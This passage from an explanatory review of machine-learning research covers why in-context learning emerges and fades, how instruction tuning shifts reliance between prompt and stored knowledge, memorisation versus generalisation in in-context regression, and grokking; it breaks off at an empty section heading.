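*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyze in detail. The network had only two layers of attention heads between its input and output layers. Each prompt contained just two labelled drawings, one of them from the query's class, and there were 12,800 classes.

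In-context learning again appeared and faded, but plain recall did not take its place. On the absent-class test, the network barely rose above chance even at the end of training. When the prompt again included the correct label, but attached to the wrong drawing, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. It had learned which labels go with which characters, but could use this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the prompt. The researchers call this *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

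The change was a switch in the sense used here, but it was slow, and both solutions were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. On swapped labels, the network went from mostly following the prompt to always following the associations it had learned in training.

The two solutions share part of their mechanism. For in-context learning, first-layer heads copy information about each drawing onto the label that follows it. Second-layer heads then attend to the label whose drawing resembles the query and copy that label to the output. In the hybrid, the second layer still attends to a label and copies it, but the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead of the previous one. The information the second layer receives at each label therefore no longer depends on the drawing beside it. Singh and colleagues think the first layer converts each label into a stored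 representation of what its class looks like, though they could not verify this directly.

Two experiments showed that the switch happened in the first layer. When the researchers took networks from various points in training and replaced each one's second layer with the one from the end of training, behavior followed almost the same course as before, except at the very beginning. When they froze the first layer at a given point, behavior stopped changing from then on.

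### How a rival can help

Because in-context learning shares a layer with the hybrid solution, it can develop faster when the hybrid also works than when it is the only solution that works. Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in every sequence, which made stored associations useless, and the network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training and settled on the hybrid.

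That second layer might have kept traces of an earlier in-context phase, so they also trained a network on sequences that only the hybrid could solve and took its second layer at different points in training. Layers taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million sequences still made in-context learning possible. Earlier ones were too undeveloped, and later ones had probably become too specialised. A network that had fully learned the hybrid never went back to in-context learning, even on data where copying would have worked.

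In-context learning and the hybrid therefore compete for the first layer, but learning the hybrid also builds the second layer that in-context learning needs. A solution that will later be replaced can appear early partly because the model is already learning its replacement.

Singh and colleagues capture this in a toy model in which gradient descent adjusts four vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ to minimise

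$$\left(\|a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\right)\,\|d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

Starred vectors are the target values. The product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, so a mechanism works only when all its parts are right. Both mechanisms need $b$ and $c$, which represent the second layer. In-context learning also needs $a$, and the hybrid needs $d$, which represent the two uses of the first layer. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. The hybrid is slower to learn because $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has only 20. The constant $\mu$ is a small loss that in-context learning can never remove. With $\mu = 0.1$, gradient descent nearly learns $a$ but later erases it as $d$ develops. With $\mu = 0$, the mechanism that is learned faster takes over and remains.

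This gave a prediction they could test. In ordinary training, the prompt contains a different drawing of the same character as the query, so the match is imperfect. When they made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted. The same change kept it from declining in 12-layer networks, but that comparison is less conclusive because the unmodified run had not fully lost in-context learning when training stopped.

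### Rare classes and common classes

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the fading by how much data the network has seen about each class. Their idealised learner mixes two predictors:

$$f = \alpha\, g + (1-\alpha)\, h$$

Here $g$ recalls an answer from the query alone, $h$ averages the labels in the prompt, weighting each by its example's similarity to the query, and $\alpha$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that can differ for every input. The error of $g$ shrinks as it trains on more examples of a given query. The error of $h$ cannot fall below a certain level, because irrelevant labels in the prompt always get some weight. Chan and colleagues prove that if standard learning rules train $\alpha$ and $g$, the average loss approaches that of the better choice for each input.

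To see how the better choice changes, suppose there are ten possible labels and each class always has the same label. One estimator that Chan and colleagues use for recall gives the correct label a probability of $(N + 0.5)/(N + 5)$ after $N$ examples of the class. Suppose copying gives the correct label a probability of 0.97 whenever the prompt contains a match, which is a loss of 0.030.

| Examples of the class seen | Probability from recall | Loss from recall | Better predictor |
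|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | Copying |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.36 | Copying |
| 100 | 0.957 | 0.044 | Copying |
| 145 | 0.97 | 0.030 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.004 | Recall |

A common class that supplies one query in ten reaches 145 examples after about 1,450 sequences, while a rare class that supplies one in 10,000 needs about 1.45 million. Between those points, the learner recalls stored answers for the common class and copies from the prompt for the rare one. Because each class crosses over separately, an average over many classes could look like a smooth drift. If copying made no errors, recall would never overtake it, which fits the result with identical drawings.

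Chan and colleagues tested the idea on a two-layer transformer with five common and five rare classes of artificial inputs. They varied the dataset size from 64 to about a million examples but always trained for 50,000 updates, so this experiment isolates the effect of dataset size, which the longer runs do not. In-context learning faded as the dataset grew, and it faded sooner for the common classes. When they added enough noise to the inputs to make recall unreliable, in-context learning did not fade.

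Some results fit the theory less well. In one Omniglot experiment with very noisy drawings, a network trained only to recall never outperformed one trained only with helpful prompts, yet the ordinary transformer lost in-context learning as the dataset grew. When every prompt contained a match, so both solutions could in principle be perfect, in-context learning partly declined on Omniglot but lasted through millions of steps on the artificial data. Chan and colleagues could not measure which solution was slightly better in those cases, so they could not check whether the theory predicted them correctly.

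In Singh and colleagues' 2025 account, in-context learning comes first because gradient descent finds it faster. In Chan and colleagues' gating account, it comes first because the network hasn't yet seen enough examples of each class to recall reliably. The speed account gives no obvious reason why dataset size should matter when the number of updates is fixed, or why one network would copy for rare classes while recalling common ones. The gating account assumes that the network can learn to copy, and it cannot explain why copying was so hard to learn when it was the only option. The two fit together reasonably well, with speed and shared circuits explaining how in-context learning gets started and the number of examples explaining where it survives longest. Both require recall to have some final advantage, however small, for in-context learning to disappear.

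### Signs of the same change in pretraining

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) looked for transience in language models in *Dual Process Learning*. A reader can tell that "wug" is an adjective in "the gluck is wug" without having seen the word before. Anand and colleagues call the corresponding ability in a model *structural in-context learning*, which still works when random numbers replace the model's stored representation of a word.

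Researchers examined checkpoints of MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained with different random seeds. At each checkpoint, they trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a word was a noun or an adjective. For words represented by random numbers, the classifier's accuracy rose sharply early in pretraining and fell to chance by the end. They saw a similar rise and fall in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next token. Part of the fall could come from the test itself, since random numbers may become less similar to the model's real word representations as those develop.

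A second test avoids that problem by using real words in the wrong places, as in "the happy is dog". On this test, the models moved from classifying words by position towards classifying them by identity. The benefit of context also faded faster for common words than for rare ones, as expected from Chan and colleagues' theory. The move from position to identity looks like a switch because the test puts the two solutions in conflict. But the published curves average over many words, so they cannot show whether each word switches at an identifiable point.

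Neither result means that language models lose the general ability to learn from prompts. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training on natural language may preserve this ability, because language has a very large vocabulary in which a few words are far more common than the rest. Both properties delayed the fading in their experiments.

### Less reliance on the prompt after fine-tuning

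Fine-tuning on very little data can make a model use the prompt less and recall stored answers more. Chan and colleagues trained Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live. They then put a different, invented city in the prompt before asking each question. The original model gave the prompt's city all eight times. The fine-tuned model gave it four times, the memorised city twice, and another made-up name twice.

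Developers usually fine-tune on a much broader set of requests and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that when the prompt contradicted what a model had learned in pretraining, the model's reliance on the prompt rose early in instruction tuning and then declined. The decline is surprising because one would expect instruction tuning to make a model pay more attention to its prompt. It occurred with three common instruction datasets and with Llama, Mistral and Pythia models.

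*Context-Parametric Inversion* explains its result by the mix of training examples. Some questions can only be answered from the supplied text. The model does badly on these at first, so they dominate early training and push attention towards the prompt. In other examples the text repeats something the model already knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France, so copying and recall both give the right answer, as in the image-label task. Once the model does well on the first kind, it can lower its loss further by using stored knowledge on the second, and attention moves away from the prompt. Changing the data to counter this shift brought only limited gains.

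A model can keep the ability to use its prompt even when it relies on the prompt less. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, asked eight open models from five families to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text. Most did worse after instruction tuning, but only when the prompt included the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Without the template, performance recovered and sometimes exceeded the original model's. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, retrieved 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The template therefore seems to cue a way of answering that relies less on the prompt, while the ability to answer from the prompt remains in the weights.

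Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three models before and after instruction tuning, using prompts that contained a false statement such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". They counted how often each model followed the false statement:

| Model family | Single sentence: before → after tuning | Detailed passage: before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
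| Llama | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much less likely to accept a bare false statement, but it made little difference when a longer passage supported the same falsehood. Relying less on the prompt is arguably an improvement for the bare statements. Largely the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning, but their influence changed. In the untuned models, suppressing the five heads most responsible for following the prompt cut the rate of following it by 31 to 83 percentage points.

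On this evidence, the change during instruction tuning is better described as a drift than a switch. Tuning changes how often a model follows its prompt, which also depends on the wording and the template. But Pandere and colleagues compared only the start and end of tuning. Tracking individual facts through the intermediate checkpoints might reveal many small switches, as with the rare and common classes.

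The direction of the drift depends on the data. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models tuned on examples with supporting text rely more on the prompt and less on stored knowledge. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions with eight documents attached, and varied whether none, four or all of the documents came from the exam's subject. Models trained with more documents from the exam's subject scored higher when the test documents supported the right answer, but they scored lower when there were no documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer.

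Whether a model learns to use both the prompt and its stored knowledge well seems to depend on a mixture of conditions in pretraining. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial text learned to do this only when documents repeated facts, sometimes contradicted themselves, and mentioned some facts far more often than others. These models answered from their weights for familiar facts and from the prompt for unfamiliar ones, much like Chan and colleagues' gate.

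## Learning the general method or memorising the training tasks

In some of the label-recall experiments, researchers could not calculate which of the two solutions fit the data slightly better. In-context linear regression avoids this problem because both solutions have exact formulas. Researchers can therefore compute how well each solution does and how close a trained network's answers come to each.

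### Two ways to estimate the task

A task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $t$. The experimenter draws random inputs $x_1, \dots, x_{16}$, each also a list of eight numbers, and computes an answer for each:

$$y_k = t \cdot x_k + \text{noise}$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$. A transformer reads the pairs in order and predicts each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the earlier pairs. To predict well, it has to work out $t$ from the prompt.

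Training uses a fixed pool of $M$ tasks, whose entries are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Each training sequence uses one task picked at random from the pool, with fresh inputs and noise, so $M$ measures task diversity. The number of sequences is both the dataset size and the training length, because no sequence repeats.

*Ridge regression* estimates the task from the prompt alone:

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

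Here $X$ stacks the earlier inputs, $Y$ stacks their answers and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least-squares fitting with a slight pull towards zero. It works for any task drawn from the bell curve, including tasks outside the pool.

The *discrete estimator* assumes that the task is one of the $M$ in the pool and takes a weighted average of them:

$$\hat t_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

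A task's weight falls exponentially with its squared error on the prompt, so after a few examples one task usually has nearly all the weight. With this method, a network uses the prompt only to identify which stored task the examples come from.

The difference is easy to see with tasks of one number instead of eight. Suppose the pool contains only the tasks 2 and −1, and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$:

| Prompt | True task | Ridge estimate | Discrete estimate |
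|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1,\ y=2$ | 2 (in the pool) | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| $x=1,\ y=1$ | 1 (not in the pool) | 0.80 | 1.99 |
| The same pair four times | 1 (not in the pool) | 0.94 | 2.00 |

The discrete estimator is correct on the familiar task after one example. On the unfamiliar task, more examples bring the ridge estimate closer to the truth, but they only make the discrete estimator put more weight on the wrong answer.

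For any finite $M$, the discrete estimator has the lower expected training loss, which in these experiments is the average squared error. The prediction that minimises squared error is the mean of the answer given everything in the prompt. For sequences built from the pool, the discrete estimator computes exactly that mean. Any other predictor $f$ pays an extra loss equal to its average squared distance from the discrete predictor $f_{\text{disc}}$:

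$$\mathbb{E}(f-y)^2 - \mathbb{E}(f_{\text{disc}}-y)^2 = \mathbb{E}(f-f_{\text{disc}})^2$$

Ridge gives different answers, so its extra loss is positive. This loss shrinks as the pool grows, because a very large pool covers the bell curve so densely that the two estimates converge. Most of the extra loss comes from early in the prompt, where knowing the pool helps a lot because a few pairs cannot determine eight unknown numbers.

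The crossover formula therefore implies that a Bayesian learner with enough data ends up with the discrete estimator at every finite $M$, but trained transformers often do not.

### More tasks push one way, more training the other

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on task pools of different sizes, for 500,000 updates of 256 sequences each. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched the discrete estimator and did badly on new tasks. As the pools grew, the networks moved towards ridge and eventually matched it on new tasks, which left their training loss higher than the discrete estimator's.

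Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks might still be memorising, but imprecisely. They blurred each stored task in the discrete estimator into a small cloud and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still did better than this blurred estimator.

They then held the pool fixed and increased the number of sequences. The extra training moved the network towards the discrete estimator and away from ridge when the pool was smaller, but closer to ridge when it was larger. The direction reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, whether they enlarged the batches or doubled the number of updates. In a smaller network, it reversed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

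This *task diversity threshold* roughly doubled each time the number of entries per task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Adding layers or width to the small network raised the threshold.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tracked how networks reached their final behavior during training. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on pools of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and one more on a new task for every sequence. Each run lasted 150,000 updates of 1,024 sequences. By the end, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like the discrete estimator, those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge, and those trained on 182 or 256 were in between.

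Networks with 16 to 128 tasks took a detour. Their error on new tasks first fell towards ridge's and then rose to the discrete estimator's. The low point came later for larger pools:

| Tasks in the pool | Update with the lowest error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |

Ordinary held-out sequences, built from the same pool, would not reveal the later decline, because the discrete estimator really is better on those.

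To visualise the detour, Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's predictions on 512 sequences at about 2,200 points in training. All the sequences used one task that every pool contained. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The second direction tracked the difference between ridge and the discrete estimator, although the analysis used no information about either. Plotted this way, networks with small pools went straight to the discrete estimator. With larger pools, the paths bent further towards ridge before turning away, and with the largest pools they went to ridge and stayed there.

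Carroll and colleagues warn that this method can produce curves with turning points even from random motion. They trust the turning points they found because these coincide with the rise and fall in performance on new tasks. The first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation.

### Measured complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain this detour through ridge by the trade-off between loss and complexity. With a small pool of training tasks, the discrete estimator fits much better than ridge and is also simpler, since it has little to store, so a network should learn it directly. With an intermediate pool, it still fits better but is now more complex, so the network should learn ridge first and switch later. With a large pool, it fits only slightly better and is highly complex, so the network should still be using ridge when training ends.

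The measurements support the first part of this account. The calculated loss gap shrank as the pool grew. At the end of training, networks trained on the smallest pools had a lower estimated local learning coefficient $\lambda$ than ridge networks. The estimate rose with pool size and passed the value for ridge networks at about the pool size where detours began.

Other measurements were less clear:

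- Above 32 tasks, the estimated $\lambda$ of the discrete solution stopped rising, although storing more tasks should make it more complex. The networks may have learned only an approximation to the estimator.
- With the largest pools, no network reached the discrete estimator, so there was no $\lambda$ to measure. That it is much more complex than ridge there is an assumption.
- During training, $\lambda$ jumped near the turning point for some pool sizes, as expected. For larger intermediate pools the jump was faint or absent. A general fall in $\lambda$, which affected all the networks late in training, may have hidden it.
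- The sampling procedure behind the estimates had not fully settled for the networks with the smallest pools.

Carroll and colleagues also did not use their values of $\lambda$ to calculate when a network should move away from the ridge solution. Like the gridworld results, their results test the order of events but not the timing.

### Predicting outputs with three parameters

A quantitative prediction requires a measure of complexity for solutions a network has not reached. Wurgaft and colleagues used description length. They wrote each predictor as a short program, added any data it needs, such as the list of memorised tasks, and compressed the result with four standard compression tools. They took the smallest file size as their estimate of the complexity $K$.

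Besides the urn task described earlier and linear regression, they studied a classification task in which the network labels a noisy item. The general predictor compares the item with labelled items in the prompt, and the memorising predictor compares it with items stored during training. In all three settings, they model the log odds of the memorising predictor against the general one as

$$\eta(N, M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \Delta K(M)^{\beta}$$

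- $N$ is the number of training updates and $M$ is the number of tasks.
- $\Delta L(M)$ is the general predictor's average loss on training sequences minus the memorising predictor's. It measures how strongly the data favour memorising.
- $\alpha$ reflects diminishing returns. An ideal Bayesian learner's evidence would grow in proportion to $N$, but a network's loss falls more and more slowly, so the model lets evidence grow as $N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, four times as much training would provide only twice the evidence.
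- $\gamma$ sets the overall rate at which evidence builds up.
- $\Delta K(M)^\beta$ is shorthand for $\log 2\,(K_{\text{mem}}^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta)$, the memorising predictor's extra complexity cost. $\beta$ sets how heavily the network penalises complexity.

The trade-off is the same as in the crossover formula, except that the complexity penalty here stays constant during training instead of growing with the logarithm of the number of examples.

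The model converts $\eta$ into a probability, $s(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, and uses it to mix the two predictors' outputs:

$$\text{prediction} = s(\eta)\,P_{\text{mem}} + (1 - s(\eta))\,P_{\text{gen}}$$

The formula's only free parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the networks' outputs at 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $M$ and kept the rest for testing. They did not use the networks' weights. They repeated this in 72 settings with different network widths, prompt lengths and task sizes, with 11 training runs in each setting. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' outputs, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn networks' outputs, and had an agreement of 0.92 with the classification networks' outputs. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse.

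This is an unusually close fit, but it mostly shows that the formula can interpolate within the range of conditions used to fit it. Researchers also had to know both predictors in advance, which is rarely possible for a language model. The complexity measure failed in three of the classification settings, where Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the general program by five to get a good fit.

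A harder test is to predict when memorising takes over. Setting $\eta = 0$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N^*(M) = \left[\frac{\Delta K(M)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

More tasks increase the top of the fraction and decrease the bottom, so the fraction grows. The exponent is greater than 1, so it magnifies this growth. With $\alpha = 0.5$, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time. The formula therefore predicts that the time to memorisation grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

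Results from the urn networks confirmed this. To see the takeover, Wurgaft and colleagues had to allow 100,000 updates for up to 128 urns, 2 million for 256 and 10 million for 512. The last two points deviated from the predicted curve because the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than expected.

This result need not conflict with the regression experiments, which measured an earlier point in training. In Carroll and colleagues' table, 16 times as many tasks delayed the turning point only about twelvefold. In Raventós and colleagues' small networks, the delay grew even more slowly, as $M^{0.47}$. Those figures give the time when a network is closest to ridge or does best on new tasks. $N^*$ is the later time when it has become as close to the memorising predictor as to the general one, and a network that starts to turn fairly early can still take a very long time to reach it.

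Wider networks memorised more readily, so the boundary between memorising and the general method moved to larger pools of training tasks. The fitted $\beta$ fell roughly exponentially with width, which suggests that larger networks penalise complexity less. This is consistent with the higher thresholds Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network. However, $\beta$ is fitted to the same outputs it helps to explain, so it describes the effect of width but doesn't explain its cause.

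### Whether enough training always leads to memorising

Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors during training, but approached the memorising one faster. Both observations can be true because the two predictors give similar answers when the pool of tasks is large, so a network that is becoming more accurate gets closer to each of them. The two groups disagree about whether such a network would eventually leave ridge if training went on long enough.

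Some evidence suggests that longer training would not move the threshold. Raventós and colleagues extended training of their small networks to 2 million updates, and the threshold stayed where it was. The $M^{0.47}$ trend, in which four times as many tasks roughly double the delay before the turning point, broke off above 1,024 tasks. It should have continued if larger pools merely delayed the turning point. Networks trained on more than 1,024 tasks kept approaching ridge until training ended, though their learning rate had been falling, which may have made a late change harder.

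Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, propose a definite limit. Their networks predict the next state in sequences from a pool of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. The general method counts which states have followed the current one in the prompt. The memorising method works out which stored chain produced the sequence. They distinguish three ranges of pool size:

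| Number of chains | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below the first threshold | Memorises without ever learning the full general method |
| Between the thresholds | Learns the general method, then memorises |
| Above the second threshold | Keeps the general method indefinitely (their hypothesis) |

The first threshold depends on which mechanism forms faster. Between the two thresholds, the general method lasts longer as the number of chains, $K$, grows, roughly in proportion to $1/(K_2^* - K)^2$, where $K_2^*$ is the second threshold. Halving the distance to $K_2^*$ makes it last about four times as long, and at $K_2^*$ the formula gives an infinite time. Gibson and colleagues attribute the second threshold to capacity, because above it the network does not seem able to store and retrieve any of the chains reliably.

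If they are right, networks with large pools are not a counterexample to the crossover formula. The formula compares solutions the network can represent, and an accurate memorising solution would not be among them. Carroll and colleagues consider the same explanation for their regression networks but cannot confirm it. It would mean that a network with 2.65 million weights cannot make good use of about 256 tasks, only some 2,000 numbers in total. They also suggest that training was too short, that the network had become less able to change by then, or that gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference here.

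Networks do not always finish memorising once they have started. With a constant learning rate, some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks levelled off partway, although the formula predicts that they should memorise fully. Lowering the learning rate during training often helped, but in the regression setting this worked with a warm-up of 500 updates and failed with one of 5,000.

### Blended answers and the word "switch"

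Near the boundary, a network blends the two predictors. In the one-number example with the prompt $x=1$, $y=1$, ridge estimates the task as 0.80, and the discrete estimator, which is the memorising predictor, estimates it as 1.99. A network with equal weight on both would act as if the task were about 1.40. The discrete estimator has 88% of the weight at $\eta = 2$ and 12% at $\eta = -2$.

The change is still a switch in the sense used here, because the memorising predictor becomes the more influential one at an identifiable point, $\eta = 0$. The balance changes quickly but smoothly around that point. Unlike the copies in the exam-question experiment, a single network here can fall between the two predictors.

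Gibson and colleagues found two mechanisms in the network trained on the Markov task by cutting its internal connections one at a time and measuring the effect. A blend of outputs alone would not show that there are two. In the general circuit, the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what came next. In the memorising circuit, the same layer combines information from the whole sequence into a summary of which chain is present, and later parts of the network use that summary to retrieve the stored probabilities.

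Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that the same sequence of behaviors can occur without separate circuits. They studied kernel regression, which makes predictions by comparing a new prompt with the training prompts using a fixed measure of similarity, so it cannot develop new internal parts. On the regression task, it learns simple parts of the target function first and needs more data for the complicated parts. With few training prompts, it learns only the average of the tasks in the pool. With more, it learns a cubic approximation of the discrete estimator, which is very nearly ridge regression. With more still, it adds higher-degree terms, which pull its estimates towards the nearest stored task.

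In this account, ridge regression is an unfinished version of the discrete estimator, and a learner generalises well only because it has not yet fully fitted its training data. The theory relies on approximations, but its predictions matched experiments with up to 50,000 training prompts. It also separates the effect of dataset size from that of training length, whereas the two increase together in the transformer experiments.

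Turnbull and Simon then tested an implication of the theory on transformers. The higher-degree terms depend on irregularities in the pool, the ways its tasks differ statistically from a perfect bell curve. When they removed these irregularities but kept the number of tasks the same, the transformers took much longer to memorise. A large random pool may therefore preserve the general method mainly because it closely resembles the bell curve. If so, a developer could delay memorisation by choosing tasks more carefully instead of adding more.

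In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) find a similar effect of diversity in an exactly solvable model. They derive the full course of training for a transformer reduced to one simplified attention layer. With 10 training prompts, training error falls close to zero while error on new tasks rises. With 100 prompts, error on new tasks falls throughout. A limitation is that each prompt has its own task, so diversity and dataset size increase together. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention models of this kind cannot represent the discrete estimator, so they cannot reproduce the later move from ridge to memorised tasks. Bai and Huang do not call their result a phase transition in the strict sense, which would require a sharp change as the network and dataset become infinitely large.

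## From memorised answers and surface shortcuts to general rules

In the regression experiments, longer training could replace a general method with memorised tasks. Networks trained on arithmetic can instead memorise their training examples first and learn the underlying rule much later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around from 96 to 0 like hours on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn about it only from the equations it appeared in. The researchers trained on half of the 9,312 equations in the full division table and tested on the other half.

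Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 updates. Held-out accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 updates and was not close to perfect until nearly a million. The dataset was fixed, so only the length of training increased. This is a switch between solutions because the memorised answers already fitted the training half of the data. Ordinary held-out tests can detect it, unlike the switch between bracket rules.

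The delay depended on dataset size. Power and colleagues trained on different fractions of the equations in another table, which gave the results of combining rearrangements of five objects. Between 25% and 30% of the equations, each percentage point they removed increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% made it five to eight times as long. With much more data, held-out accuracy rose at almost the same time as training accuracy.

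*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a gentler law to simple feed-forward networks on modular arithmetic. The time to generalise is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the data fraction, and falls much more weakly with network width. Under that law, cutting the data fraction from 30% to 25% would make generalisation take only about 1.5 times as long. The tasks and networks differ, but the comparison suggests that no single power law describes the delay close to the smallest workable dataset.

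*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the general solution that small transformers learn for modular addition. The network represents numbers as angles on a circle. Rotating by the angle for $a$ and then by the angle for $b$ gives the angle for $a+b$, and the wrap-around happens automatically. This mechanism grows gradually during training, and the memorising components disappear later, so held-out accuracy jumps more suddenly than the network changes internally.

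### The cost of memorising one more example

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small:

$$\text{total loss} = L(w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower $L(w)$ by becoming more confident, but that takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit (a mechanism in the network that computes answers) *efficient* if it gives confident answers with small weights. When a network has two circuits, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

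The rotation circuit gives the right answer to any new equation, so its weight penalty does not depend on the size of the dataset. A memorising circuit has to store each new equation, so its penalty grows with the dataset. Suppose memorising takes a squared weight size of 1 per example and the general circuit takes 1,500 in total. With $D$ examples, the penalties are $\alpha D/2$ and $1{,}500\,\alpha/2$, so the general circuit has the smaller penalty once there are more than 1,500 examples. Since $\alpha$ cancels, the strength of weight decay should not affect this *critical dataset size*.

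The earlier result that more data of the same kind never reverses a tie assumes that each solution has a fixed complexity. A memorised table is an exception because it becomes more complex with every example.

To compare the two costs, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on datasets large enough that almost all of the output came from the rotation circuit. The networks trained on random labels needed larger weights to reach the same confidence when the dataset was larger, while dataset size made no difference for the others.

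Efficiency explains which solution wins, but the general solution wins late only if its circuit is also slower to learn. In a simulation with two hard-coded lookup tables, one for each solution, grokking appeared when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn. There was no delay when both tables were learned at the same speed, and the general table never took over when it was less efficient.

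*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) supports the idea of a race between memorisation and generalisation. Networks with far more capacity than they needed to memorise their dataset still generalised immediately, so instead of using capacity alone to explain the delay, the paper compares the time a network takes to generalise with the time it takes to memorise random data of the same complexity. Extrapolating its fitted laws, the paper predicts that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would consistently show delayed generalisation.

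The efficiency account is incomplete, because Power and colleagues' most dramatic example used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. They also do not explain why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

### Reverting to memorised answers

If a critical dataset size exists, a network that has learned the general rule should lose it when training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues tested for this loss, called *ungrokking*, using addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 equations. They trained one-layer transformers on all the equations, then continued training on only a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the equations outside the subset fell from near-perfect to near zero. The drop occurred at almost the same subset size for every strength of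 weight decay, as predicted.

This is strong evidence for the account. Ordinary forgetting usually follows training on something new, but the second stage used only some of the original examples, and the general rule still fitted all of them. Removing data was enough to make the network lose the rule. The same pattern appeared on many other tasks.

A second prediction was that networks trained from scratch near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, might end up with a blend of both and generalise late and only partially. Varma and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended this way, one of them with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully.

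This evidence is weaker because the theory allowed for blends but did not require them, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the partial runs would have generalised fully with more training.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking is a phase transition in the strict sense. They treated the modulus as the size of the system and measured order in the networks' internal representations. Their results strongly favoured a true transition over a smooth change, but did not show which type of transition it is.

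The boundary also depends on how a network is trained. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports a method that speeds up grokking when data are scarce, without adding examples.

### Critical sizes for text

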